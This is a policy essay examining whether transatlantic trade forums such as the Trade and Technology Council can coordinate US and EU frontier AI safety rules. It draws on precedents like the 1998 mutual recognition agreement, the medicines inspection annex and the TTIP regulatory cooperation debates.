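# Can transatlantic trade forums coordinate frontier AI safety rules?

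## Trade forums, frontier AI rules and degrees of coordination

The United States and the European Union regulate many of the same products under different laws. Since the 1990s they have used trade and economic channels to try to narrow the differences in areas such as telecommunications equipment, accounting rules, car standards and, from 2021, artificial intelligence. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is a hard case for this method because the EU regulates developers in advance through a law, the AI Act, while the US relies on state laws, courts, voluntary testing and national security powers. Whether trade officials can bring the two sets of safety requirements closer depends on what they control, which requirements are at stake, and how much coordination one has in mind.

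### What a trade forum is

A trade forum is a standing or negotiated channel between two governments, led by trade or economic officials, that handles regulation as part of commercial relations. The most recent standing example is the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). When it first met, in Pittsburgh in September 2021, its American chairs were the secretaries of state and commerce and the US Trade Representative (USTR), according to USTR's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021). Two executive vice-presidents of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, chaired for Europe. Officials at that level can set priorities, press agencies to talk to each other and trade concessions across fields, but they mostly cannot write safety rules themselves. Their meetings usually end in a joint statement that has political weight but no legal force.

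A treaty body has a firmer legal basis, because governments have accepted legal obligations and set up an institution to oversee them. Such a body might oversee a treaty like the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, credits the protocol in *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* with cutting the use of those chemicals by over 97%. A regulator-to-regulator dialogue brings together the agencies that hold the legal powers, so they can change how they supervise firms without waiting for ministers, within the limits of their statutes. In standards organisations, technical experts, many of them from companies, write voluntary standards that a law may later refer to.

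In AI, the boundary between trade officials and regulators is less clear than these definitions suggest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the government, belongs to the Commerce Department. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is part of the Commission. The chairs of a trade forum can therefore put the two bodies in touch directly, as the TTC's chairs announced they had done in April 2024 in USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024).

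The TTC had two predecessors. President George W. Bush and the EU's leaders created the Transatlantic Economic Council on 30 April 2007, by signing the White House's *Framework for Advancing Transatlantic Economic Integration* (2007). It brought US cabinet members and European commissioners together at least once a year to speed up, among other things, the removal of "unnecessary differences between our regulations". The leaders left financial regulators out of this arrangement to some extent, since the existing dialogue between those regulators kept its own work programme. Then came an attempt at a full treaty, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). Negotiators began in July 2013 and held 15 rounds, the last in October 2016, before the talks came to a standstill, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *What is the current situation with regard to the TTIP?*

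The TTC met six times between September 2021 and April 2024. Its founders wrote in the first joint statement that its work was "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side, meaning each government's freedom to set and change its own level of protection. This clause meant that no TTC agreement could oblige either side to change a law.

The newest arrangement is the Turnberry deal, which President Donald Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen struck in Scotland in July 2025. It is mainly about tariffs. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), which set out the terms that August, also commits the two sides to work on car standards, a mutual recognition agreement for cybersecurity and "unjustified digital trade barriers". It contains no commitment on AI safety rules. EU member states gave their final approval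 on 25 June 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026). The EU's main tariff concessions lapse at the end of 2029 unless it renews them, according to the European Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing*.

### What frontier AI safety rules ask for

Laws usually identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The safety rules for their developers come in several types. *Risk assessment* requires a developer to record which severe harms its model could cause, how likely they are and what it will do about them. *Model evaluation* means testing the model itself, for instance for its ability to break into computer systems or assist with a biological weapon. Rules on the *security of model weights* protect the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can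 run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Incident reporting* requires the developer to tell an authority when something has gone badly wrong. In an *outside audit*, someone the developer does not control checks whether it has kept its commitments. A government may also have the *power to block a release* or order a model off the market.

Some frontier AI rules are easier to coordinate than others. Evaluations produce data that a second government can read as well as the first. Companies and their home governments will hesitate to send secret details of how model weights are protected abroad. It is hard to picture either side giving the other the power to block a release.

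European and American rules reflect different habits about when a government should step in. Europe tends to legislate in advance and, where the possible harm is grave, to act before the science is settled, which is the core of the precautionary principle. Defenders of this approach argue that compensation is worth little after an irreversible harm, and that companies can plan around a rule they already know. The US tends to let new products onto the market, leave particular uses to the agencies that already oversee each sector, and rely on lawsuits and enforcement once harm appears. Defenders of that approach argue that legislators guess badly about young technologies, that courts judge real injuries rather than imagined ones, and that people also lose something when a useful product arrives late. Neither side is consistent, since the US requires approval before a new drug goes on sale and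 EU law lets people sue the makers of defective products.

### Degrees of coordination

Suppose a developer in California has trained a new model and wants to know, before releasing it, whether it could help a person with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Biologists design harmless stand-ins for the tasks involved. One group of volunteers attempts them with the model's help, and another with only an internet search. The company runs the test with the model's refusals switched off, to measure its underlying capability, and again with them on, to measure what an ordinary user could get from it. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's "uplift", and someone has to set a limit on how much is acceptable.

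If both governments want such an evaluation but do not coordinate, the developer faces extra costs. *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (OECD, 2016) divides such costs into specification, conformity assessment and information costs. The company might have to build different safeguards for each market (specification), run the evaluation twice (conformity assessment) and pay lawyers to find out what each authority wants (information). Each degree of coordination below removes more of these costs than the one before, but also requires a government to give up more control.

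The weakest form of coordination is *exchange of information*. CAISI and the AI Office tell each other how they test for biological misuse and, as far as confidentiality rules allow, what they found. Each still makes all its own decisions, but both give up staff time and some secrecy. Secrecy matters more here than in most fields, because a detailed report on what a model knows about pathogens is dangerous in itself and full of trade secrets. The OECD argues from a game-theoretic model that even exchanging information can bring significant gains, because a regulator who knows a partner's plans and preferences can avoid some differences without giving up the final say.

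The next level is *shared terms and test methods*. The two bodies agree on what counts as uplift, who qualifies as a novice, how long the volunteers get and whether the model's refusals are turned off. A government gives up the freedom to design its own test and can no longer improve the method without consulting the other side. Each government still sets its own threshold, so one may tolerate a result that the other finds alarming. The TTC's list of jointly defined AI terms belongs at this level.

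With *acceptance of each other's test data*, the developer needs only one evaluation. The AI Office uses CAISI's results but draws its own conclusion, which may still be that the model needs stronger safeguards in Europe. It gives up the right to insist on a new test, so it has to trust that the American testers were competent and that the developer did not coach the model. Chemicals regulators already do this under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, in which governments accept safety tests from one another's laboratories. The OECD estimates that the system saves more than €309 million a year. It also calls this a rare case where the costs and benefits of regulatory co-operation have been measured, so the figure provides little evidence of what other fields could expect.

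Mutual recognition means that each side keeps its own requirements but accepts the other's tests, inspections or certificates. Under *mutual recognition of certificates*, the foreign body supplies the test data and also decides whether the model complies, so each government gives up control over who applies its rule. An American test house would certify that the model meets the EU's requirement on biological misuse, and a European one could certify against an American requirement if there were one.

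The EU and the United States already have a 1998 mutual recognition agreement covering several kinds of product. In the Turnberry statement, the European Commission reaffirmed that American bodies can certify telecommunications equipment for the EU market. But by 2007, according to the White House, the two sides wanted to move resources away from implementing the agreement's annex on medical devices and into "a more productive bilateral collaboration". These two cases are thin evidence, but they fit what the OECD would predict, which is that governments should accept stricter and costlier checks where a faulty product could do more damage. A test for biological misuse is about as far along that scale as a test can be. Drawing on *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), the OECD adds that such agreements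 work only where the underlying rules already differ little and the regulators trust each other.

In an *equivalence decision*, one government finds that the other's rules achieve a result comparable to its own and accepts firms that comply with them. (EU privacy law calls this adequacy, and US derivatives law calls it substituted compliance.) The Commission might decide, for example, that a developer who has met an American duty to evaluate for biological misuse has thereby met the European one. It would stop applying its own rule to that developer but could withdraw the decision later. One government can make such a decision alone and quickly. In April 2020, the OECD recounts, the US Food and Drug Administration let health workers use respirators that met other countries' requirements even where the responsible American institute had not approved them. Equivalence requires a rule on the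 other side to compare with, however, and voluntary AI tests may not count as rules.

In the strong form of mutual recognition, both governments commit to accepting each other's rules. The OECD finds few examples of this outside the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, except in narrow fields such as EU-US trade in organic food. The Turnberry promise on car standards would be another example if the two sides carry it out.

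*Harmonisation*, the strongest degree of coordination, means that both sides adopt the same legal requirement. The US and the EU would each oblige the developer to run the same evaluation, with the same threshold and the same consequence for crossing it. Neither government could then tighten or loosen the rule by itself without breaking the match, which is a serious constraint when the science of evaluation changes from year to year. The OECD also warns that common rules rarely mean seamless enforcement, so one authority might fine a developer for a sloppy test that the other lets pass.

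Governments can use several of these at once and in any order. An equivalence decision, for example, does not require a prior deal on certificates. The OECD suggests, as a hypothesis, that co-operation is easier between a large economy and a small one because it is clear which of them sets the rules. The US and the EU are both used to setting rules, so they may find co-operation harder.

### What would count as success

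The OECD says regulatory co-operation can let governments handle a risk that none could handle alone, reduce needless costs for firms, and save regulators effort by pooling expertise. By these standards, a trade forum succeeds on frontier AI if it leads at least one government to change what it requires of developers, what it accepts as proof or how it acts on a danger, and if protection against severe harm does not fall on either side of the Atlantic.

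In the pathogen evaluation example, a forum would pass this test if the developer could run the evaluation once and satisfy both governments. It would also pass if a warning from CAISI led the AI Office to demand a safeguard it would otherwise have missed. The second case requires only an exchange of information, so a low degree of coordination can still be a modest success. A joint statement or a glossary would not pass by itself. The test includes the condition about protection because two governments could harmonise their rules fully by abolishing their evaluation duties, without making anyone safer.

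The change also has to last. If it disappears when the officials who agreed it leave, developers cannot plan around it and regulators cannot rely on it. The words "because of it" exclude cases where the rules come closer together for reasons unrelated to the forum. For example, a developer may apply the EU's test worldwide because running two tests is inconvenient, or government scientists may agree on a common method at a conference unconnected to the forum.

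## The case for coordinating through a trade forum

People who want a trade forum to take up frontier AI mostly ask for a regular channel led by ministers, rather than a common law. Through it, the two governments can agree how to test models and in time rely on some of each other's results. Advocates' best evidence comes from other industries, especially the inspection of medicine factories.

### Who makes the case

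American companies in Europe backed the TTC from the start. When it first met, Susan Danger, chief executive of the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU), named AI among the issues with "tremendous scope for joint EU-US leadership, but also potential for renewed trade barriers" (AmCham EU, *Trade and Technology Council*, 2021). She wanted the forum to build trust and tie new technologies to global standards. Companies that sell on both sides of the Atlantic have a clear interest in coordination because they would pay for any duplicate tests. They may be pressing less hard now. On 1 December 2026 the chamber's members met the US ambassador to the EU and an assistant secretary of state. AmCham EU's list of topics from the meeting includes the Turnberry deal, supply chain security and digital commerce, but not AI safety rules.

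Alex Engler's *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation* (Brookings, 2023) found "near perfect overlap" between the principles in the draft AI Act and those in the main American guidance documents, but far more divergence than convergence in the actual rules. It credited the EU-US Trade and Technology Council with "early success" because the council had started to work out common ways to measure whether AI is trustworthy. But the comparison dealt mainly with hiring, credit and online platforms, and the EU had not yet settled its rules for general-purpose models.

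In *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, also for Brookings, Joshua Meltzer (2023) proposed that forums such as the G7 and the TTC work out the substance of cooperation on these models and that trade agreements then turn it into commitments. The trade agreement between New Zealand and the United Kingdom already provides for cooperation on AI, which gives the proposal some precedent.

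Antonio Calcara (2026) is the most recent of these authors and the least hopeful. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, Calcara considers the TTC unlikely to return in its old form and a grand agreement on AI out of reach for now. Calcara suggests regular dialogue so neither side surprises the other, joint assessments of security risks, and a small informal group on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips abroad. The brief is mostly about chips, so it supports co-operation on safety rules only indirectly, but Calcara expects shared standards and monitoring to matter more as AI capabilities spread beyond hardware into models and software.

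One of the obstacles in the brief no longer exists. In April 2026 the EU was outside Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. On 25 June the Commission confirmed that the EU had joined, according to Li Dan's report in the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn on the US offer of an AI partnership.

The most senior supporter is von der Leyen. On 17 June 2026, after US authorities had forced the developer Anthropic to block access to its latest models, she told G7 leaders that the US and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, she argued that each side uses the other's technology and that their financial systems are connected. She was asking for safe access to the best models rather than common safety requirements, but a government that wants such access may have to discuss those requirements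 too.

### The argument

A few developers, most of them American, train the frontier models and sell the same ones on both sides of the Atlantic. Engler points out that companies often tailor hiring or lending AI to one country and its language, which reduces the effect of conflicting rules. Frontier developers are less able to do this because they train each model once, so a requirement about how they train or secure it affects every customer. With so few firms, governments would also have only a short list of evaluations to agree on.

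Duplicate evaluations cost developers money and take up the time of regulators' experts. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If the AI Office has them repeat a test that CAISI has already run well, they have less time to examine a model that nobody has tested.

Supporters have to explain why trade officials should be involved when scientists at the two bodies could try to solve this themselves. One reason is that an agency with a full workload at home tends to put off foreign co-operation, and a minister can give it a deadline. Trade officials can also offer something in another field in return, which a network of evaluators cannot. Calcara argues that the current US administration will not accommodate European interests out of goodwill, so Europe needs leverage from the parts of the AI supply chain it controls. The Dutch company ASML, for example, leads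 the world in the machines that print circuits onto chips.

Not everyone who supports transatlantic co-operation on AI supports putting trade officials in charge of it. Engler calls exchanges between regulators in the same sector the most critical step. In *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, the German Marshall Fund, another think tank, recommends a dialogue between lawmakers about children's safety and red lines for high-risk AI.

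Finally, supporters argue that two governments can agree on an evaluation method without agreeing on when the state should step in. The EU could require a biological evaluation by law, the US could run it with companies that volunteer, and both could use the same protocol. The TTC's founders relied on this idea when they promised to respect each other's regulatory autonomy. *How Wide is the Atlantic?*, a 2026 conference summary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, offers some encouragement. It concludes that the two sides "still trade standards and borrow instruments" and differ less than most people assume.

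### The mixed record of the 1998 agreement

The US and the EU built their 1998 mutual recognition agreement much as supporters of a trade forum would recommend. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes how trade officials on both sides negotiated the framework and regulators negotiated the annexes. The annexes covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and the inspection of medicine factories. More than 100 chief executives, organised as the Transatlantic Business Dialogue, pressed officials for timetables. The negotiators finished on 20 June 1997, and the two sides signed on 18 May 1998, according to the FDA's progress report on the medical devices annex.

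The telecommunications part led to changes in how the United States certified equipment. The US Federal Communications Commission, which had certified all new equipment itself, began to let private laboratories do it. European officials doubted that Washington could vouch for American laboratories, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that now houses CAISI, set up a programme to oversee them. American agencies changed what they accepted as proof, at least partly because of a trade negotiation. A forum on frontier AI would have to bring about the same kind of change.

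The electrical safety annex failed. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, was supposed to recognise laboratories that EU member states had designated. The two sides disagreed about how those states assessed the laboratories on site, and the EU's official reasons record "numerous consultations" that did not resolve the dispute. EU ministers then suspended the EU's obligations under the annex in full, through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003*. Nicolaidis and Shaffer attribute the failure to a lack of demand. American manufacturers could already get their products tested without much difficulty, their trade association had at first opposed the annex, and nobody in the US pressed OSHA to carry it out.

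The Commission tried again through the Transatlantic Economic Council, the TTC's predecessor, this time asking OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations that their products were safe. OSHA opened a consultation in October 2008 and received more than 60 responses, according to EC&M's *Fair Trade*. OSHA (2010) published its analysis two years later and kept its requirement for independent laboratories, so the trade forum had prompted a review but not a change in the rule.

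The medical devices annex also stalled, and the two governments never fully implemented the original annex on medicine factories. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that in August 2004 the Commission concluded from such experiences that recognising certificates without aligning the underlying standards had proved unattainable. That conclusion is awkward for supporters of a trade forum. One difficulty with such recognition is that testers have to learn two sets of standards and the company still has to meet both, so much of the expected saving disappears. On this evidence, governments can share tests even if they differ about when to regulate, but the tests have to measure similar things and have similar criteria for passing.

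### How the medicines annex recovered

In 2017 the two sides replaced the annex on medicine factories, and the new version works. It covers "good manufacturing practice", the rules on how a factory makes, checks and records its products. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023), the FDA and European authorities had before then sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even when it had a strong record.

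Each side first examined the other's inspectors. The EU already audited the inspectorates of its member states, and in September 2014 it invited the FDA to watch. The auditors checked each inspectorate against 78 indicators and observed its staff at work in factories. The FDA then made its own assessment, reading national laws, conflict-of-interest policies, samples of inspection reports and inspectors' training records. The EU finished its assessment of the FDA in mid-2017. To pass, an authority had to be "capable", meaning that it had the legal powers, money, trained staff and enforcement tools to do the job, but it did not have to use the same procedures as the FDA.

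The new annex took effect on 1 November 2017, when the FDA had approved only a first group of countries that included France, Italy and Spain. Germany followed in June 2019. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that Slovakia completed the list of 28 member states on 11 July 2019, five years after the assessments began. From that day, EU importers no longer had to repeat quality tests on human medicines made and tested in the US, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The FDA finished the same assessments for veterinary medicines on 29 May 2026.

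Neither side gave up much control. Each can still inspect any factory at any time, and the two can respond differently to the same report. The FDA still decides for itself whether to approve a new drug. Under a similar arrangement for AI, AI Office staff would watch CAISI run an evaluation and check the testers' training and independence. If satisfied, they would use CAISI's later reports without repeating the work, but would still decide for themselves what safeguards Europe needs.

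The annex seems to have succeeded because the regulators themselves wanted it. They were short of inspectors, and the FDA says it can now send more of them to riskier factories elsewhere, though it set no target and gives no figure for the inspections saved. The two sides also started from quality standards that the agency calls "essentially harmonized", so they avoided the problem the Commission had identified in 2004. Congress had removed a legal obstacle in 2012 by allowing the FDA to share certain trade secrets with foreign governments that could protect them. The FDA also judged countries one at a time, so the first could benefit without waiting for the rest.

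It is harder to say how much credit trade officials deserve. The FDA began observing the European audits about a year after the TTIP talks opened, and the work continued after the talks stalled. Supporters of trade forums can argue that without the 1998 agreement there would have been no annex to revive. Sceptics can reply that the regulators succeeded once they had their own reasons to cooperate.

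Supporters also often cite aviation as a precedent. The US and the EU signed a safety agreement in 2008, in force since 2011, under which each side's aviation authority relies on much of the other's work when it certifies an aircraft. How closely the second authority reviews the aircraft depends on the risk. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, European regulators carried out their own review of the redesigned plane and cleared it about two months after US regulators did. The agreement survived, partly because it allowed Europe to conduct that review. Europe also needed engineers who could do the work, so a regulator that relies on another still needs its own experts.

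### Can this work without settled tests?

One objection is that medicine manufacturing and aircraft are mature industries. Inspectors have known for decades what a well-run production line looks like, whereas nobody has settled how much biological uplift a model may give a novice, or how best to measure it. The medicines annex gives this objection some support, because even regulators who trust each other have kept the newest products out of it. The EMA notes that the annex does not currently include experimental medicines or advanced therapies, which cover gene and cell treatments, and that the two sides have yet to decide on human vaccines.

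Nicolaidis and Shaffer offer the best reply. They argue that regulators who work together under a recognition agreement become familiar with each other's methods and that their standards may then converge, so the two sides do not always have to agree on standards first. Engler adds a reason to start early. The EU had to produce many AI standards quickly and might make its choices before American regulators had properly engaged. A common method costs more to adopt once each side has built its own tests and companies have paid to comply.

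These replies are persuasive for exchanging information and developing shared tests, where a government loses little if the science changes. They are weaker when governments rely on each other's results, because the medicines regulators needed five years even with a common standard to check each other against. But speed may be less of a problem than it looks, because the FDA approved inspectorates rather than individual factories, and a similar approval could outlast many generations of AI models.

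State regulation in the US is a further difficulty. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that the two governments could not extend the 1998 approach to services regulated mostly by US states. State laws are also the main source of binding American rules for frontier developers, and neither the US Trade Representative nor the Commerce Department writes them.

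## Safety rules as trade barriers, and safety rules as non-negotiable

Supporters of a trade forum assume that both governments want their safety rules to be more compatible. Two groups reject joint rule-making in such a forum, for opposite reasons. The Trump administration regards foreign digital and AI rules as burdens on American companies and wants trade talks to reduce them. Many European politicians and campaigners think trade negotiators should have no say over how much the law protects people.

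### Foreign rules as a burden on American firms

Vice President JD Vance set out the American position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he wanted a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations, according to The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*. Vance did not dismiss every safety concern. He also argued that large companies can afford to comply with heavy rules and small ones cannot, citing the EU's privacy law as an example.

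The US Trade Representative (USTR) has made the same complaint part of trade policy. Every year the office has to publish the National Trade Estimate, an inventory of significant foreign barriers to American exports and investment. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the inventory helps American negotiators reduce or eliminate those barriers. USTR (2026) submitted the latest edition on 31 March 2026. *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”* (St. Louis, 2026), a critique from the American consumer group Public Citizen, reports that both this edition and the 2025 edition list the AI Act as a trade barrier. The listing has no legal effect, but it gives negotiators a specific barrier to ask the EU to reduce or remove.

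The economic argument starts with the cost of compliance. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told USTR that the AI Act and several other EU laws each cost, or probably will cost, major US technology firms more than $100 million a year. It expects indirect losses, such as delayed products and reduced investment, to be much larger. The estimate for the AI Act covers the whole law, most of which has nothing to do with frontier models, and it comes from a submission arguing that these laws are trade barriers. If ten firms each paid $100 million, the total would be under 1% of the $109.1 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024, a figure from testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Direct compliance costs therefore look affordable for the largest developers, but they would be harder for a start-up to bear.

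Delay may matter more than legal costs. If a tool that helps doctors catch a disease reaches patients a year late, they lose a year of its benefits, and regulators rarely hear from people harmed by a product they never had. There is some evidence that European law slows the spread of AI. In 2024 Apple held back AI features for iPhones in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restrains the largest online platforms. Meta withheld a model that could interpret images, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. But neither company was objecting to a duty to test for severe harms, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

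Frontier AI gives the American side another argument, which concerns who should make the rules. A European rule on how developers test or secure a model governs work that mostly happens in California, where American authorities can observe it, yet Americans have no vote on the rule. Developers cannot easily limit its effect to Europe, because they train each model only once. A government has a legitimate interest in how foreign law affects its companies' work at home, and a trade forum is an obvious place to raise the issue.

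The US government has backed these complaints with threats. On 16 December 2025 USTR accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service providers and warned that US law allows fees or restrictions on foreign services, according to MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US, EU Feuds on Digital Rules Set to Erupt in 2026* (2025) reported that the State Department also imposed visa bans on five Europeans. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner and an architect of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms.

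The US has gone further with smaller partners. *The New Containment Doctrine*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, examines trade agreements in which Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia promise not to discriminate against American digital services. Only Malaysia's text preserves a right to regulate in the public interest. None of the six agreements had entered into force when CSIS wrote the paper, and the clauses do not mention AI safety. CSIS still sees the agreements as a precedent, because they make digital regulation something a government can trade away for lower tariffs.

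### The Carolina Principles

In September 2026 the administration took its case to the G20 group of large economies, whose members include the EU. A White House official said before a meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, launched the Carolina Principles at the meeting on 1 September. A day later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that all 20 members had agreed to them (IANS, 2026).

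The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) is milder than the U.S. campaign for it. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* describes an agreement to favour existing regulators and to focus rules on demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical risks. But the principles contain no clause against new regulators and never mention AI by name. Ministers aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to reserve new regulation for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. A European official could argue that the AI Act's duties for frontier developers address such a problem, since no older EU law required anyone to test a general-purpose model for its ability to help make a pathogen.

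One principle puts the American economic argument into an agreed text by saying that governments should consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors" when they weigh up a regulation. This is sensible, and "among other factors" leaves room for the harm from an accident. But the principles do not suggest how to compare that harm with the opportunity cost. This comparison is difficult for frontier AI because, although an official can estimate what a three-month delay costs a developer, nobody has a good estimate of how much the delay reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

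The Carolina Principles also offer little support for common rules. Under them, each member writes its own policies and is expected to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies. Kratsios told the ministers that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators, according to Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, a report by Turkey's Anadolu news agency. He had spoken more bluntly at a summit in New Delhi in February, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Boston Global Forum, *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He was referring to centralised international control rather than a bilateral forum. Still, an administration that holds this view will probably use a forum to seek reductions in European rules and resist new ones for its own developers.

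### Does the AI Act discriminate against American firms?

Discrimination is the charge that would justify retaliation. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from a think tank that specialises in technology policy, calls for the US to use the part of its trade law that allows penalties for unfair foreign practices. ITIF accepts that the EU has every right to regulate digital markets. It considers regulation legitimate when it is neutral, proportionate and based on evidence, and a trade problem when its design or application "overwhelmingly" targets American firms. The paper's main example is the DMA, so the argument needs some adjustment to apply to the AI Act.

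In law, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The main formal difference is that a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, which is a small administrative burden. Mistral, a French developer, has the same safety duties as an American competitor once its models cross the same threshold. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models in late 2023, partly to protect their own developers, which suggests they expected the rules to apply to European companies too.

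Almost any rule for frontier developers will still fall mostly on American companies. According to the testimony to the House committee, which cited Stanford University's AI Index, the US produced 40 leading models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. But a seat-belt requirement in a country without car factories also burdens only foreign manufacturers, and few people would call it discrimination. Frontier AI rules would discriminate if they exempted European companies with equally capable models, and the AI Act does not exempt them.

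The American suspicion has some basis in what European institutions say about dependence on foreign technology. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a Commission research report on the public sector treats reliance on non-EU AI as a threat to democratic governance. In May 2026, members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to encourage open-source AI, partly to make Europe less dependent on foreign providers. These are industrial policies rather than safety rules, but the same Commission pursues both. A regulator could also apply a neutral law unfairly, by investigating Americans more often or fining them more heavily. There has not yet been enough enforcement of the AI Act to judge whether this is happening. The Commission did at least start broadly, sending its first requests for information to more than 30 AI providers on 1 September 2026, the day Kratsios launched his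 principles (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

### Why Europeans want protection levels left out

The EU has publicly answered the charge of discrimination by saying that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies" (Briefly, *Bursting AI bubble may be EU's "secret weapon" in clash with Trump*). The Commission also insists that the DMA and DSA are not part of trade negotiations, as CSIS notes, despite the Turnberry deal's promise on digital trade barriers.

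One reason for this stance is democratic accountability. The Parliament and the member states' governments negotiated these laws in a process that voters could follow, at least in outline. A trade negotiator who reopens one of them behind closed doors can undo a compromise without defending the result in an election. Another reason is that trade talks allow governments to swap concessions across fields. Supporters of a trade forum count this as an advantage, but defenders of regulatory autonomy see it as the main danger, since a government under pressure over car tariffs might give up a safety rule. Unlike the people who benefit from the lower tariff, those whom the rule would have protected from an unsafe model do not know who they are.

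This position leaves room for cooperation. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a resolution adopted on 20 May, warns that external interference could dilute EU standards and defends the EU's right to regulate. It also calls for cooperation between regulators, praises trade and technology councils with like-minded partners, and asks the Commission to work towards a global minimum of protection against the most serious AI risks. The resolution passed by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, so most members evidently accept coordination that raises other countries' standards. However, the resolution is not binding, and finding a partner for such coordination is harder than supporting it.

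The Commission has been less firm about the AI Act than about the DMA and DSA. In November 2025 an unnamed senior EU official said that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible adjustments to the Act, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Fortune (2025). Discussing adjustments with a foreign government does not amount to trading the law away. But the Commission's clearest statements that digital rules are not negotiable concern the DMA and DSA, which govern online platforms, and a developer or campaigner cannot assume that those statements also cover frontier AI.

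### Regulatory chill and the TTIP chapter

European distrust of trade forums owes much to the fight over TTIP, a trade treaty that the EU and the United States never completed. More than three million people signed a petition against it and a similar agreement with Canada. Campaigners attacked TTIP's plans for investor tribunals and its chapter on regulatory cooperation. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, argued that the chapter would give American officials and large companies influence over European laws before elected politicians had seen them.

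The campaigners feared *regulatory chill*, in which a government weakens, delays or abandons a rule because it expects trouble from a trading partner. Suppose the AI Office wants developers to repeat their biological misuse tests after every major update to a model. Under a TTIP-style chapter, the Commission has to announce the plan early, so that American officials and companies can object before there is a public draft, and then assess its effect on transatlantic trade. Developers supply detailed figures for the cost of the extra tests, whose benefit is a small and uncertain reduction in pandemic risk. American regulators ask for a meeting and send questions, and each round takes staff time. After a year the AI Office settles for a test every two years. No foreign official has vetoed the stricter proposal, and the public may never learn that it existed.

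The text contained many of these procedures, but no veto. The Commission's February 2015 proposal would have required each side to publish a list of planned regulations at least once a year. Each side's impact assessments would have had to consider effects on trade and investment, as well as the other side's approach to the same problem. Regulators would have discussed planned rules at the other side's request. A new Regulatory Cooperation Body would have overseen the work, but could not have adopted legal acts. The proposal also preserved each side's right to take timely measures at the level of protection it considered appropriate. Critics were therefore right about early notice and the trade test. Delay was a plausible side effect, which the Commission had tried to limit.

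The American proposals went further in one respect. Negotiating documents that Greenpeace Netherlands leaked in May 2016 show that the US wanted to let anyone with an interest petition a regulator to change or repeal a rule, for example because it had become more burdensome than necessary. A consumer group could have used the same procedure to complain that a rule no longer protected people, although companies usually have more money for such petitions.

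Defenders of the chapter could point out that much of it described existing practice. The Commission already considered trade effects in its impact assessments, and World Trade Organization rules already require governments to notify one another of many draft product rules. The extra chill might have been slight, but nobody can measure it because TTIP never took effect and officials leave little record of the rules they quietly drop.

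### American pressure on EU rules since 2025

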